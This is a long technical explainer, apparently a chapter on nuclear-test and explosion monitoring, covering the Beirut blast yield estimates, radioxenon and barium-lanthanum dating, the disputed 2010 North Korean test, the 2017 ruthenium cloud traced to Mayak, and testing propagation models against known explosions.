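The Beirut explosion is a useful test because many other kinds of evidence exist. The Lebanese government said that about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate had exploded. Pilger and colleagues estimated the yield from infrasound, seismic waves and satellite radar. *Trilateration of blast wave arrival time* (Karlsen, Farrimond and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from video and reviews earlier estimates based on video, the fireball and the crater.

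| Evidence | Estimated yield, kilotons | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Infrasound, period | 0.86–1.47 | Formula comes from nuclear tests |
| Infrasound, pressure and typical winds | 0.22–1.35 | Stratospheric wind uncertain |
| Seismic P waves | 0.13–0.34 | Little energy entered the ground |
| Building damage seen by radar | 0.4–2 | Buildings differ in strength |
| Blast arrival times in videos | 0.3–0.94 | Camera positions and timing |
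| Growth of the fireball | 0.24–0.9 | Covers only the first moments |
| Crater | 0.3–1.0 | Depends on the soil |

The seismic estimate is a lower limit because its formulas assume a buried explosion in good contact with the rock, and a surface explosion may put as little as 0.1% of its energy into seismic waves. Pilger and colleagues also obtained 1.08 kilotons from the seismic data by another method, but they had assumed a yield of 1.1 kilotons when calculating the stress on the ground, so that figure is not independent evidence.

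Videos probably give the best estimate of the yield. The blast wave's arrival time at a known distance depends on the yield, and over a kilometre or two the weather has little effect on it. Karlsen and colleagues took 38 arrival times from an earlier study and ran 10,000 calculations, each with a different set of ten. The best fit was 0.52 kilotons and placed the explosion within 43 metres of the centre of the warehouse. The earlier study had obtained 0.5 kilotons, but the agreement confirms the calculation more than the data because both studies used the same 38 times.

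Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the explosive itself. Ammonium nitrate does not explode exactly like TNT, and *Beirut explosion* (2020) cites an analysis in which the blast was weaker than that of an equal TNT explosion at close range and slightly stronger farther away. A method that uses the fireball should then give a lower yield than one that uses distant pressure, even if both measurements are perfect.

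Combining the evidence can narrow the range of yield estimates, but the result depends on how much weight each kind gets. In *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation*, Patel, Krofcheck and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to weight seismic, crater, radar and photographic data, but not infrasound, and estimated a yield of 0.34 to 0.48 kilotons. They treated the crater as a source with little systematic error, although they noted that crater size depends heavily on the type of ground and how wet it is. Their range just excludes the best video estimate, which suggests the range is too narrow.

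The government said the warehouse held 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. Ammonium nitrate has about 40 to 50% of the explosive energy of TNT, so that amount should have produced 1.1 to 1.4 kilotons if all of it exploded efficiently. A yield of 0.52 kilotons corresponds to about 1,000 to 1,300 tonnes. Either much of the material burned or scattered without exploding, or the warehouse held less than the government said. The infrasound estimates run from 0.22 to 1.47 kilotons, so they are consistent with both amounts.

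## Tracing airborne material back to its source

Radioactive gas and dust carried by the wind can show whether an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves and infrasound can't. But reactors release some of the same isotopes, and the material may drift for days before it reaches a sensor. Analysts therefore have to work out what kind of source released it, when and where.

### What escapes from an underground test

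An underground nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium into hundreds of isotopes. Most of them end up in the melted rock around the device. Xenon is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts and doesn't condense as the cavity cools. Some of it can leak out through cracks. Workers may also release it hours or weeks later, when they ventilate a tunnel to recover their instruments.

Monitoring stations measure four radioactive forms of xenon, which analysts call radioxenon. The two most useful here are xenon-133, with a half-life of 5.25 days, and xenon-135, with a half-life of 9.14 hours. Stations report their concentrations in millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. One becquerel is one decay per second.

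Xenon-140 is a gas with a half-life of only 13.6 seconds. It decays through caesium-140 into barium-140, a solid that sticks to dust and lasts for weeks, so an air filter can catch it far away. A reactor accident can also release barium-140, but normally along with many other solids. Barium-140 that arrives without them suggests that xenon escaped within seconds or minutes of the fission that produced it.

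### What isotope ratios show

The ratio between two isotopes of the same gas is a better guide to the source than the amount of either one. Wind dilutes both isotopes equally, so it changes how much of each reaches a station but not the ratio between them.

The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 is high soon after an explosion. It is low in a reactor that has run for weeks, because a lot of xenon-133 has built up and neutrons have destroyed much of the xenon-135. Xenon-135 also decays much faster than xenon-133, so the ratio halves about every 9.9 hours once the gas has escaped. After five days it has fallen by a factor of more than 4,000, so old gas from an explosion can look like gas from a reactor.

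Iodine complicates the calculation because both xenon isotopes also form from radioactive iodine during the first hours and days. If the cooling rock traps the iodine, xenon from that iodine no longer reaches the gas, and the ratio depends on when the rock trapped it. An odd ratio may result from an unusual source, an unusual release time or early separation of the xenon from the iodine.

### The barium–lanthanum clock

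Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, and this pair gives a better date. If only xenon escaped, the drifting material starts with no lanthanum at all. Every barium atom that decays then adds a lanthanum atom. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 12.8 days and lanthanum-140 one of 1.68 days, which gives

La / Ba = 1.15 × [1 − 2^(−t / 1.93)]

where La and Ba are the two activities (decays per second) and t is the time in days since the xenon escaped.

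| Days since release | Ratio of lanthanum-140 to barium-140 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.12 |
| Much later | 1.15 |

The clock works well for the first few days. A ratio of 0.92 means about four and a half days have passed, and a 5% error in the ratio shifts the date by 12 to 15 hours. By the tenth day the ratio has almost stopped changing, and a reading 5% too high exceeds 1.15, above which the formula gives no date.

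De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, argued that such material had come from a secret test. He dated the fission to 06:00 UTC on 11 May 2010, with a window from the start of 10 May to the start of 12 May. A later correction moved the best estimate to about 17:00 on 11 May.

### Radioxenon from reactors and isotope plants

Power reactors leak a little xenon in normal operation, but plants that make medical isotopes can release much more because they dissolve freshly irradiated uranium. *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (Wright, 2013) collects background measurements from East Asia. The figures below are in millibecquerels per cubic metre.

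| Station | Samples | Average xenon-133 | Level exceeded by 5% of xenon-133 samples | Highest xenon-133 | Highest xenon-135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takasaki, Japan | 1,088 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 4.77 | 0.56 |
| Beijing | 144 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| Guangzhou, China | 689 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 17.02 | 0.95 |
| Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia | 30 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Not detected |

A reading of 2 millibecquerels of xenon-133 would be unusual at Takasaki, but civilian sources have produced more than twice that. Xenon-135 is a better warning sign because none of these stations had recorded as much as 1 millibecquerel of it.

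Analysts can use stack data, which are measurements of what leaves a plant's chimney, to estimate how much of a reading came from that plant. Suppose a station records 1.2 millibecquerels of xenon-133. If the analyst knows only that a nearby isotope plant sometimes adds up to 5, they can conclude very little from the reading. If the chimney record and the weather together predict 0.9, with an uncertainty of 0.3, the plant explains the reading. If the plant was shut that week, the analyst has to look for another source. The prediction still depends on the transport model, and where plumes from several plants overlap, the errors add up.

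The xenon background also changes as countries build new plants. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* (2015) warned about a medical isotope reactor planned for Busan, South Korea. Had it been running in 2013, its emissions would probably have hidden the xenon from North Korea's test that year.

### Running the wind backwards

A transport model can follow material forwards from a suspected site, but when the site is unknown, analysts usually run it in reverse. They release simulated particles at the station during the hours it was sampling, reverse the wind, and record where the particles were at each earlier time.

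The result is a source–receptor sensitivity, which gives the reading that a release of one unit, at a given place and time, would have produced at the station. Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*, write the relation as

φᵢ = Σ Mᵢⱼ Sⱼ

where φᵢ is measurement i, Sⱼ is the amount released in place-and-time segment j, and Mᵢⱼ is the sensitivity. Their search area had 4,000 grid cells for every three-hour step, but they had only 30 measurements. Thirty backward runs, with ten million particles each, therefore replaced many thousands of forward runs.

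The possible source region for one measurement consists of all the places and times with a sensitivity above zero. This region grows as the model runs further back in time, so a single reading taken a week after a release may be consistent with a source anywhere in half a continent. Several readings from the same release narrow the region, because the source must lie where their individual regions overlap in both place and time.

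Inversion searches for the place, time and amount of a release that best explain all the readings together. In an invented example, three stations record 40 units, 20 units and nothing above a detection limit of 5. A release of one unit at site A would give them 4, 2 and 0.1, and one at site B would give them 1, 2 and 3. Ten units from site A would produce 40, 20 and 1, which fits because 1 is below the detection limit. No release from site B fits, because one large enough to explain the first two readings would also have produced a reading well above the limit at the third station.

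Van Leuven and colleagues did this in two ways. One finds the release at each grid cell that minimises a cost, roughly

F = exp{(1/N) Σ [ln(measured) − ln(predicted)]²}

with adjusted values near the detection limit so that non-detections count too. A perfect fit costs 1. They excluded places with a cost above 2, which corresponds to predictions that are typically wrong by a factor of more than 2.3. Their other method is Bayesian. It gives a probability for each combination of location, start time, end time and amount, so the answer includes an uncertainty for each of them. The best-fitting place may still be wrong. When they tested the cost method on synthetic readings from a release at a known place, two of its three best locations from deposition data were about 500 kilometres off, although the true site fitted almost as well.

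### Errors in the wind

Small wind errors accumulate along the path. Wright estimates the error in a modelled path at 20 to 30% of the distance travelled, although in some reported cases the modelled path ran in the opposite direction from the real one. Okinawa is about 1,600 kilometres from North Korea's test site, so an error of that size would be 320 to 480 kilometres, enough to move the estimated source into China or Russia.

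If a model misplaces a plume, it also gets the amount of material wrong, particularly near the plume's edge. Two of the highest deposition readings that Van Leuven and colleagues studied came from Gävle and Stockholm in Sweden. With weather data on a 1-degree grid, their model predicted about a hundredth of the measured amounts. With a 0.1-degree grid, its predictions were still too low, by factors of 6 and 9. An analyst who used the coarser data and only these two stations would have overestimated the release by a factor of about a hundred.

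As with infrasound, analysts express this uncertainty with an ensemble of runs, each with a different version of the weather. If material from a suspected site reaches the station in only 2 of 50 runs, the claim is true only if the wind was unusual. The spread of the predicted amounts across runs gives the uncertainty in the release. Wright did a small version of this with two sets of weather data and got generally consistent paths.

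### North Korea's announced tests

North Korea's first three announced tests show that leakage is an unreliable sign of a test. After the first, on 9 October 2006, instruments at Kansong in South Korea measured 1.5 to 7.2 millibecquerels of xenon-133, according to Wright. The highest reading among 82 other samples there was 0.90 millibecquerels. About two weeks after the test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada also recorded traces consistent with it.

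The 2009 test was larger, but no station reported xenon that analysts could attribute to it. After the February 2013 test, stations detected no xenon from it for about 55 days. Takasaki then recorded xenon-133 and xenon-131m in proportions consistent with fission at the time of the test, and Ussuriysk in Russia recorded lower levels. By then only about one part in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 remained, so a large amount of old gas must have escaped at once, perhaps when workers opened a tunnel.

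Seismometers recorded all three tests clearly. Whether anyone detected xenon depended mainly on how well the rock and seals contained the gas, not on yield. Finding no xenon after an alleged underground test is therefore weak evidence that the test didn't happen.

### The suspected test of May 2010

On 13 May 2010, a South Korean station at Geojin, about 10 kilometres from the North Korean border, measured 10 millibecquerels of xenon-135 and 2.45 of xenon-133. The xenon-133 alone would have been unremarkable, but the xenon-135 was ten times the highest value in the background table. From 15 May, the IMS station on Okinawa found barium-140 and lanthanum-140 on its filters on eight consecutive days. According to Wright, the network had never detected barium-140 before. Ussuriysk recorded lanthanum-140 on three days, and Takasaki recorded xenon.

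De Geer concluded that North Korea had conducted a small nuclear test. Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* reported that his full proposal was two tests, in April and May, of 50 to 200 tonnes each. He proposed two tests because the xenon ratio at Geojin did not fit his simplest model of one explosion. He also drew on North Korea's 12 May announcement of successful fusion experiments. The National Interest called the scenario extremely artificial because it required two undetected tests in the same chamber a month apart.

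Wright showed that one explosion could explain the detections if the rock had trapped the iodine early. His forward simulation from the test site, starting at 06:00 on 11 May, reached Okinawa on 15 to 16 May, when the station there first found barium. A simulated release 36 hours later reached Geojin at about the right time. Backward paths from the two stations crossed only near the test site. The only other place he found that could explain both detections was a Russian naval base at Bolshoi Kamen, not far from the border.

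The other two stations fitted less well. Air leaving the test site at 06:00 went south, away from Ussuriysk, so Wright had to suppose that part of the plume had broken off and drifted north. He rejected most or all of the Takasaki readings because the ratio there on 18 May was about the same as at Geojin five days earlier, although it should have fallen by a factor of thousands in that time. Rejecting them removed some of the evidence for a test, but also a reading that no single explosion could have produced.

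The main objection came from seismic records. In a passage quoted by Richards (2015), De Geer had allowed for a yield of up to 50 tonnes, or about 200 tonnes if a cavity had muffled the explosion. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, then compared records from a station in north-eastern China for the five days De Geer had proposed with the waveforms of known explosions, and found no sign of a test. One of the three told State of the Planet (2012) that a false alarm could start a war.

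Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California later searched data from stations about 400 kilometres from the test site. Their results imply that an explosion in good contact with the rock could have gone undetected only if it was smaller than about 1 tonne. Even with the highest decoupling factor on record, about 70, the limit would be only about 70 tonnes, and it would be lower at the high frequencies that nearby stations use. This limit rules out most of De Geer's original range and Wright's upper figure of a few hundred tonnes.

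In 2015 Zhang and Wen reported a tiny seismic event at the test site just under nine minutes after midnight on 12 May 2010, using data from a Chinese station 105 kilometres away. They classified it as an explosion of about 2.9 tonnes. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) pointed out that the fusion announcement came more than seven hours before this event, so it could hardly have been about the explosion. Satellite images from before and after that date were inconclusive.

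In 2017 seismologists at Columbia University, including Schaff, Kim and Richards, found the same event in records from other stations about 200 kilometres away. Its ratio of P to S waves looked more like an earthquake's. They placed it 3 to 8 kilometres from Zhang and Wen's location, but said they had no rigorous proof that it was an earthquake. Zhang and Wen reanalysed the Columbia group's data in 2023 and still called it an explosion. The two groups could disagree because the event had a magnitude of only about 1.5 and both used a measure whose values overlap for small explosions and small earthquakes.

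German researchers found weak infrasound at three stations that fitted the same place and time. Noise produces a similar signal at Ussuriysk once or twice a week, so the chance of one in any given minute is about 0.01 to 0.02%. However, a tonne of explosive more than 200 metres down should not have moved the surface enough to make a sound that Ussuriysk could record. The infrasound therefore supports a test only if the explosion was much shallower or gas burst out of a tunnel.

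In 2024, supporters of a test took up that idea and proposed that the explosion took place near a tunnel entrance, possibly inside a steel chamber, with a yield of 0.5 to 1 tonne. A shallower explosion needs less energy to produce the same seismic waves, so the proposal also removed the conflict with the Livermore search.

The radioactive lanthanum detected at Ussuriysk does not by itself prove fission, because a reactor can make it from ordinary lanthanum, and French military exercises have released it into the air. A 2024 reanalysis of the Ussuriysk spectra found 241 counts above the background at the energy of barium-140, where 147 would be enough for a detection with a 1% risk of error. Combining three days of data made the signal clearer. This is good evidence that Ussuriysk and Okinawa recorded the same release.

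The other is a new transport model, which simulates a release at midnight on 12 May. In this model, material reached Okinawa and Ussuriysk by 15 May, which it had not done in Wright's. But when the model included rain, the predicted barium at Okinawa fell about tenfold, to less than 10 microbecquerels per cubic metre, while the measured value was 82. The weather data had much heavier rain there than local observers recorded, which may explain the difference. A station in Beijing could have provided another check, since the plume should have passed over it on the night of 16 May, but the station was out of order.

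A leak from a power reactor is a poor alternative explanation. Nearly all the xenon-140 would normally decay before it could escape, and Wright's wind analysis did not fit the known reactors in the region. A sudden runaway reaction in an experimental reactor could release the right isotopes, though nobody has identified such a reactor. The barium is strong evidence for a brief burst of fission somewhere in the region. The evidence that this was a North Korean bomb is weaker, because it depends on winds and on a seismic event that may have been an earthquake. The estimated yield has also fallen by a factor of 50 or more since 2012. A test with a yield under a tonne fits the seismic data better, but seismometers could easily miss a test that small, so the lack of a signal would hardly be evidence against it.

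### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a fission product with a half-life of about a year. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* reports concentrations from 0.8 microbecquerels to 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre. These levels were harmless, but nobody had announced an accident. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries.

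These filters held almost only ruthenium, which suggested that the source was not a damaged reactor, because that would release many isotopes. Ruthenium forms volatile oxides when hot fuel meets oxygen or strong oxidising chemicals, which can happen at a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. The filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days. Its ratio to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days, so old fuel should contain hardly any ruthenium-103. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* that the fuel had left its reactor no more than two years before.

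The researchers also ruled out a source in Romania and a satellite burning up in the atmosphere. Romania had some of the highest readings, but the plume had reached the country from the east. If a satellite with a radioactive battery had burned up, ruthenium levels should have been higher at high-altitude stations, but they were lower, according to Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*.

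France's radiation safety institute ran an inversion during the event. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* reports that the source location that best fit the measurements was in the southern Urals, and that the nuclear site most consistent with them was Mayak, a large Russian reprocessing complex. The estimated release was about 250 terabecquerels (250 trillion decays per second), most of it on 26 September. With that source, 72% of predicted air concentrations were within a factor of 5 of the measured ones.

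Van Leuven and colleagues list seven earlier estimates, which all place the release in the Urals, mostly at Mayak, between 23 and 26 September. The estimated amounts range from 130 to 1,100 terabecquerels. The agreement on location is less independent than the number of studies might suggest, because all seven relied directly on air measurements from the same event. Van Leuven and colleagues instead used measurements of material that had fallen to the ground, and located the source without any reading from within 1,000 kilometres of Mayak. Both approaches still depended on wind data, so they shared that source of error.

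Russia denied that any of this came from Mayak, and *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) sets out its official position. Rosatom, the state company that owns the complex, said none of its sites had had an incident in September or October. Russia repeated this when the International Atomic Energy Agency asked 43 countries about the release, and none of the others reported a cause either. A commission convened by a Russian institute put the release at about 100 terabecquerels and heard from a Russian inspector who had visited Mayak in November and seen nothing unusual.

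The institute's deputy director argued that if Mayak were the source, the air and soil around it would have held hundreds of thousands of times the normal amount of ruthenium. That prediction can be tested, but it depends on how high the gas rose and where rain fell. Physics Today (2019) reported high ruthenium levels at four sites near Mayak. A survey by outsiders would have been a better check than either side's figures, but Russia controlled access to the area.

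Hopp and colleagues found further evidence in old air filters from Vienna. They measured the stable isotopes of ruthenium on one filter from the days of the cloud and four from before and after. The four had natural isotope ratios, but the ratios on the filter from during the cloud differed from these by tens of percent, far more than any natural process could cause in so heavy an element.

Reactor ruthenium contains almost none of the lightest isotopes, so the amount of these on the filter shows how much of the ruthenium was natural. Hopp and colleagues estimated that 65 to 90% came from a reactor. They then used the heavier isotopes to identify the type of fuel. Fuel for making weapons plutonium spends a short time in the reactor, and nearly all its fissions are of uranium. Power-station fuel stays in much longer and builds up plutonium. By the end, plutonium accounts for more than half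 the fissions, and its fission produces a different mix of ruthenium isotopes. The ruthenium on the filter matched spent fuel from a VVER, a Russian type of power reactor.

Many countries run VVERs, so this alone doesn't identify Mayak, but few plants reprocess VVER fuel, and Mayak routinely does. Mayak had also accepted an order for an unusually concentrated cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy. Making one from fully used fuel would have required reprocessing the fuel within two years, instead of the usual three or so, which fits the age that Masson and colleagues had found. The filter is also evidence against a military accident, which had remained a possible explanation until then.

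### Why the denial was easier to test

Ruthenium-106 does not occur naturally, and what Chernobyl released had long since decayed, so there was almost no background in 2017 and any detection was relevant. In 2010, analysts had to separate some of the xenon from what reactors leak every week, and they had data from four stations, one of which probably recorded something else.

The 2017 release was also far too large to have come from a small laboratory. The inversions pointed to the southern Urals, where only one nuclear complex could have produced it, so an error of a few hundred kilometres made little difference. In 2010, an error of that size could have placed the source in the wrong country.

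Rosatom's denial was also specific. It covered named facilities and two particular months, so if it was true, the plume had to lead somewhere else. The proposed 2010 test had no announced time, depth or yield, and its supporters could change all three as new data came in. This difference grew with time, because the Vienna filters still held stable ruthenium when Hopp and colleagues examined them, whereas the barium, lanthanum and xenon of May 2010 were gone within months. Later analysts of the 2010 case could only reinterpret the stations' existing measurements.

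## Testing a propagation model against known sources

Yield estimates, plume paths and inferences from a station that detects nothing all depend on a propagation model, a calculation of how a signal or material travels from source to sensor. Researchers test how far they can trust a model by running it on ground-truth events, which are sources whose location, time and size they know independently. These can be planned explosions, mine blasts, earthquakes in the middle of a dense sensor network or releases from a monitored chimney.

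Researchers collect as many of these events as they can and set some aside. They fit the model to the rest, for example by adjusting wave speeds until the calculated arrival times match the recorded ones. Then they predict the arrival time, direction and amplitude (or the concentration, for airborne material) for the events they set aside, and compare the predictions with the records. They test on separate events because a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce the data it was fitted to, including the errors, and still predict other events badly.

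It also matters which events researchers set aside for testing. Explosions on neighbouring days share much of their weather, and waves from earthquakes on the same fault take nearly the same path through the rock. If researchers pick test events at random, most will closely resemble an event in the fitting data. Setting aside a whole year or region is a harder and fairer test, because a disputed event may not closely resemble any event used to fit the model.

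The listed locations of known sources, called ground truth (GT), also contain errors. Seismologists label an event GT5 if they know its location to within 5 kilometres, and GT0 if they know it almost exactly, which is rare. A P wave travelling at 8 kilometres per second covers 5 kilometres in 0.6 seconds, so an arrival-time error of that size at a GT5 event may come from the listed location rather than the model. According to CTBTO's *Scientific Advances in CTBT Monitoring and Verification*, the international reference list held 7,410 events of GT5 quality or better in May 2011.

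### Checking the stated uncertainty

A prediction needs a range as well as a best value, and researchers can test both. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval for the arrival time from each of 100 known shots. If the intervals are right, about 90 of them should contain the recorded time, give or take 3. If only 70 do, the intervals are too narrow, since chance would produce a count that low less than once in ten million tries.

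The shortfall also indicates how much wider the intervals should be. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the prediction, and a 70% interval extends 1.036. The true standard deviation is therefore 1.645 / 1.036, or 1.59, times the stated one.

An overconfident model produces likelihood ratios that are too extreme. Let t be the recorded arrival time, and let the claim and its rival predict times t₁ and t₂ with the same standard deviation σ. Then

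ln(likelihood ratio) = [(t − t₂)² − (t − t₁)²] / (2σ²)

Making σ 1.59 times larger divides the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by 1.59², or 2.52. A reported ratio of 1,000 should then be about 16, and a ratio of 100 should be about 6, so evidence that looked decisive may be only moderately strong. Ratios below 1 also move towards 1, so 0.001 becomes 0.064.

A coverage check needs many events. Even a perfectly calibrated model's 90% intervals will contain the true value for seven or fewer of ten shots about 7% of the time, so 7 out of 10 is weak evidence of overconfidence, although 70 out of 100 is overwhelming. Researchers should also break the result down by conditions. A model can seem well calibrated overall, with 90 of 100 intervals containing the true value, but have upwind intervals that are too narrow if the total consists of all 60 shots at downwind stations and only 30 of 40 at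 upwind ones.

Coverage alone would also pass a model that gave absurdly wide intervals for nine shots out of ten and absurdly narrow ones for the tenth. Scoring each prediction by the probability it gave to the actual reading prevents this. For a bell curve, leaving out a constant, the score is

−ln σ − (error)² / (2σ²)

and higher is better. If a model states an uncertainty of 1° and is wrong by 3°, it scores −4.5. A more cautious model that states 3° and makes the same error scores −1.6. When both are wrong by only 0.5°, the scores are −0.1 and −1.1, so the confident model wins if its confidence is justified.

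### Travel times through the earth

The standard global models for locating seismic events assign a single wave speed to each depth in the earth, which works fairly well for distant stations. At regional distances, the waves travel mostly through the crust and the top of the mantle, where wave speed varies from place to place. CTBTO notes that adding regional stations can therefore make a location worse.

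The Regional Seismic Travel Time model addresses this problem by letting the thickness of the crust and the wave speeds in the upper mantle vary across the map. Myers and colleagues developed it using tomography, which combines the travel times along many crossing paths to work out where waves run faster or slower. They had about 600,000 arrival times for Europe, Asia and North Africa, and set aside a random tenth for testing. Fitting the model to the rest reduced the variance of the prediction errors for that tenth by 32%.

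They also located a separate set of events of GT5 quality, using 16 regional arrivals for each. The location error was 17.3 kilometres with a standard global model and 9.3 with the new one. The typical uncertainty region shrank from 3,070 to 994 square kilometres, just under the 1,000 that the test ban treaty allows for an on-site inspection. The smaller regions are an improvement if they still contain the true location as often as they should. The random tenth was the easier of the two tests because most of its paths ran close to paths in the fitting data.

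Propagation models for ocean sound are harder to test against known sources. The speed of sound in the ocean varies by only a small percentage, so researchers need very precise source positions to measure the variation. CTBTO notes that they usually lack these for large underwater sources.

### The Source Physics Experiments

A travel-time test provides little information about how an explosion produces P and S waves, and the ratio between them is the main test for identifying small explosions. American laboratories ran the Source Physics Experiments at the former nuclear test site in Nevada to study this process. Between 2011 and 2016, they set off six chemical explosions in granite, with yields from about 90 kilograms to 5 tonnes of TNT.

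They used the same borehole each time. At a given frequency, a recorded wave is roughly the source multiplied by the effect of the path. If two explosions share a path, dividing one record by the other removes it:

U₁ / U₂ = (S₁ × G) / (S₂ × G) = S₁ / S₂

U₁ and U₂ are the recorded waves, S₁ and S₂ are the two sources, and G is the path. Dividing U₁ by U₂ largely cancels G, so researchers can compare S₁ / S₂ with what a source model predicts for the two yields and depths without knowing the rock between the borehole and the sensor. G does not cancel completely, because each explosion damages the rock around the next.

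In 2018 and 2019 the laboratories set off four more explosions in dry, loose sediment to test whether models that work in granite also work in ground that absorbs much more of the energy. The largest was equivalent to about 50 tonnes of TNT. For a third phase, the laboratories planned to set off an explosion where a series of unusually shallow earthquakes had occurred in 1993. Waves from the explosion and the earthquakes would then travel the same path, so any difference in the ratio of P to S waves would have to come from the sources.

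Researchers also studied where an explosion's S waves come from by recording chemical explosions at distances of up to 20 kilometres from the San Andreas Fault Observatory in California. According to CTBTO, S waves appeared only where P waves had met a boundary between rock types and partly changed into S waves. For some sensors near the surface, however, the calculated waves fit the recordings better when the model also included a little vertical shearing from the explosion itself. An analyst who applies the P-to-S test in a new region therefore needs to know about its rock boundaries as well as how strongly it absorbs each type of wave.

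These experiments are much smaller than most nuclear tests. A 1-kiloton explosion is 200 times as large as the biggest shot in granite, so applying the models to nuclear tests still requires extrapolation.

### The Sayarim explosions

Calibrating a model of how infrasound travels through the atmosphere takes repeated explosions because the winds change. In August 2009 and January 2011, the Geophysical Institute of Israel set off three large charges at the Sayarim military range in the Negev desert to test the IMS infrasound network in summer and winter. Gitterman, Given and colleagues describe the two winter shots in *Large-Scale Controlled Surface Explosions at Sayarim, Israel, at Different Weather Patterns*. The shots used about 10 and 102 tonnes of explosive, and the team recorded each detonation time to a hundredth of a second and each position to within 5 metres.

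Even for this known source, the yield had to be estimated. Pressure gauges stood 100 to 600 metres from the larger charge. The peak pressures implied a yield of 121 tonnes of TNT. The impulse, which is the pressure summed over the whole first pulse, implied 78 tonnes, and the usual conversion for that explosive gave 86. Gitterman and colleagues chose 78 because impulse is a steadier measure than a single peak. The gauges also recorded the weaker second shock that normally follows the main one. Observers 9 kilometres away heard it as a second boom and mistakenly thought that the charge had gone off in two parts.

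Teams from more than 20 countries helped set up extra infrasound arrays across the region for the tests described in *Overview of the 2009 and 2011 Sayarim Infrasound Calibration Experiments* (Fee, Waxler and colleagues, 2013). In August 2009, stations detected a 96-tonne explosion as far as about 3,500 kilometres to the north-west. In January 2011, they detected the larger of two explosions, at 77 tonnes, as far as about 6,300 kilometres to the north-east. The 77-tonne explosion carried farther than the 96-tonne one because the winter winds were stronger. No station that lay upwind in the high-altitude winds detected any of the three explosions.

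The propagation models predicted this directional pattern, the greater range in winter, and the main group of arrivals in 2009. But many stations also recorded a second group that year, slower and higher in frequency, which the models did not predict. Fee and colleagues attribute it to atmospheric features too small to appear in the weather data. They describe the match between predicted weakening and observed signals as qualitative, so the experiments support using the models to judge which directions sound will carry in more than they support calculating a yield from distant pressure. Three explosions are also far too few for a coverage check.

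In *Statistical Models for Infrasonic Propagation*, Le Pichon, Hupe and colleagues (2025) ran a very large number of simulations through realistic atmospheres to reduce the variance in the predicted loss of amplitude. Simulations can't reveal an effect that their physics leaves out, so the formulas for predicting amplitude still need testing against known explosions.

The team also used the Sayarim shots to test predictions of ground shaking. The published formulas were for buried charges, so the team first adjusted them with data from earlier surface explosions, which had shaken the ground two to three times less than buried ones. Within 10 kilometres, the readings fell between the adjusted predictions for dry and wet sediment. Farther out, they scattered too widely to fit any one formula.

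### Thirty years of Finnish explosions

The Finnish military destroys old ammunition every August and September at Hukkakero in northern Finland, usually with one explosion a day of about 20 tonnes. An array of 25 seismometers in Norway, 178 kilometres to the north, records both the waves that travel through the ground and the shaking that the sound causes when it arrives about ten minutes later. Because the ground waves give the time of each explosion, the site has produced one of the longest series of ground-truth events for infrasound.

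Blixt, Näsholm and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating tropospheric and stratospheric winds using infrasound from explosions*, analysed 598 of these explosions. They first traced sound rays through the weather data for each date. The array lies in the shadow zone that stratospheric sound passes over, and rays reached the ground within 200 kilometres for only one explosion. Yet the array detected sound from 99% of the explosions.

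An analyst who relied on the ray-tracing model would have given the lack of a signal at this array a likelihood ratio of about 1, which makes it useless as evidence. The record gives a ratio of about 0.01 for an explosion of this kind, so the lack of a signal is strong evidence that none took place.

Blixt and colleagues think that thin layers in the stratosphere, missing from the weather data, reflected part of the sound back down early. They modeled this by reflecting rays at many possible heights halfway along the path and, for each explosion, choosing the ray whose travel time best matched the recorded one. The chosen rays usually matched to within a tenth of a second, but this agreement does not test the model because they chose the rays by how well they matched.

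The direction of the sound is a better test, because they did not use it to choose the rays. A crosswind shifts the apparent direction by an angle Δθ:

tan Δθ = −W / v

W is the average crosswind along the path, and v is the distance divided by the travel time, which averaged 279 metres per second. Each metre per second of crosswind should shift the direction by about 0.21°. A plot of the measured shifts against the crosswinds in the weather data had a slope of 0.20° per metre per second and a correlation of −0.90. A simpler model that used only the wind at the height where sound normally turns back fit badly, with a slope of 0.04° and a correlation of −0.35. The test confirmed the average winds and showed that the wind at every height along the path matters.

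It is less clear how often a model needs the small layers. *Probabilistic infrasound propagation using realistic atmospheric perturbations* (Smets, Evers and colleagues, 2015) compares predictions with a year of blasts from the Aitik mine in Sweden, recorded in northern Norway. Across the ensemble of weather data, the effective sound speed in the stratosphere varied by up to 8 metres per second on average over the year, and sometimes by more than 25. Smets and colleagues found that including this variation could improve the match between predictions and recordings without adding small-scale ripples. At the distance in the Finnish case, predictions from smooth weather data failed almost completely, so the need for small layers may depend on whether the station lies in a shadow zone.

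### Correcting the atmosphere with known explosions

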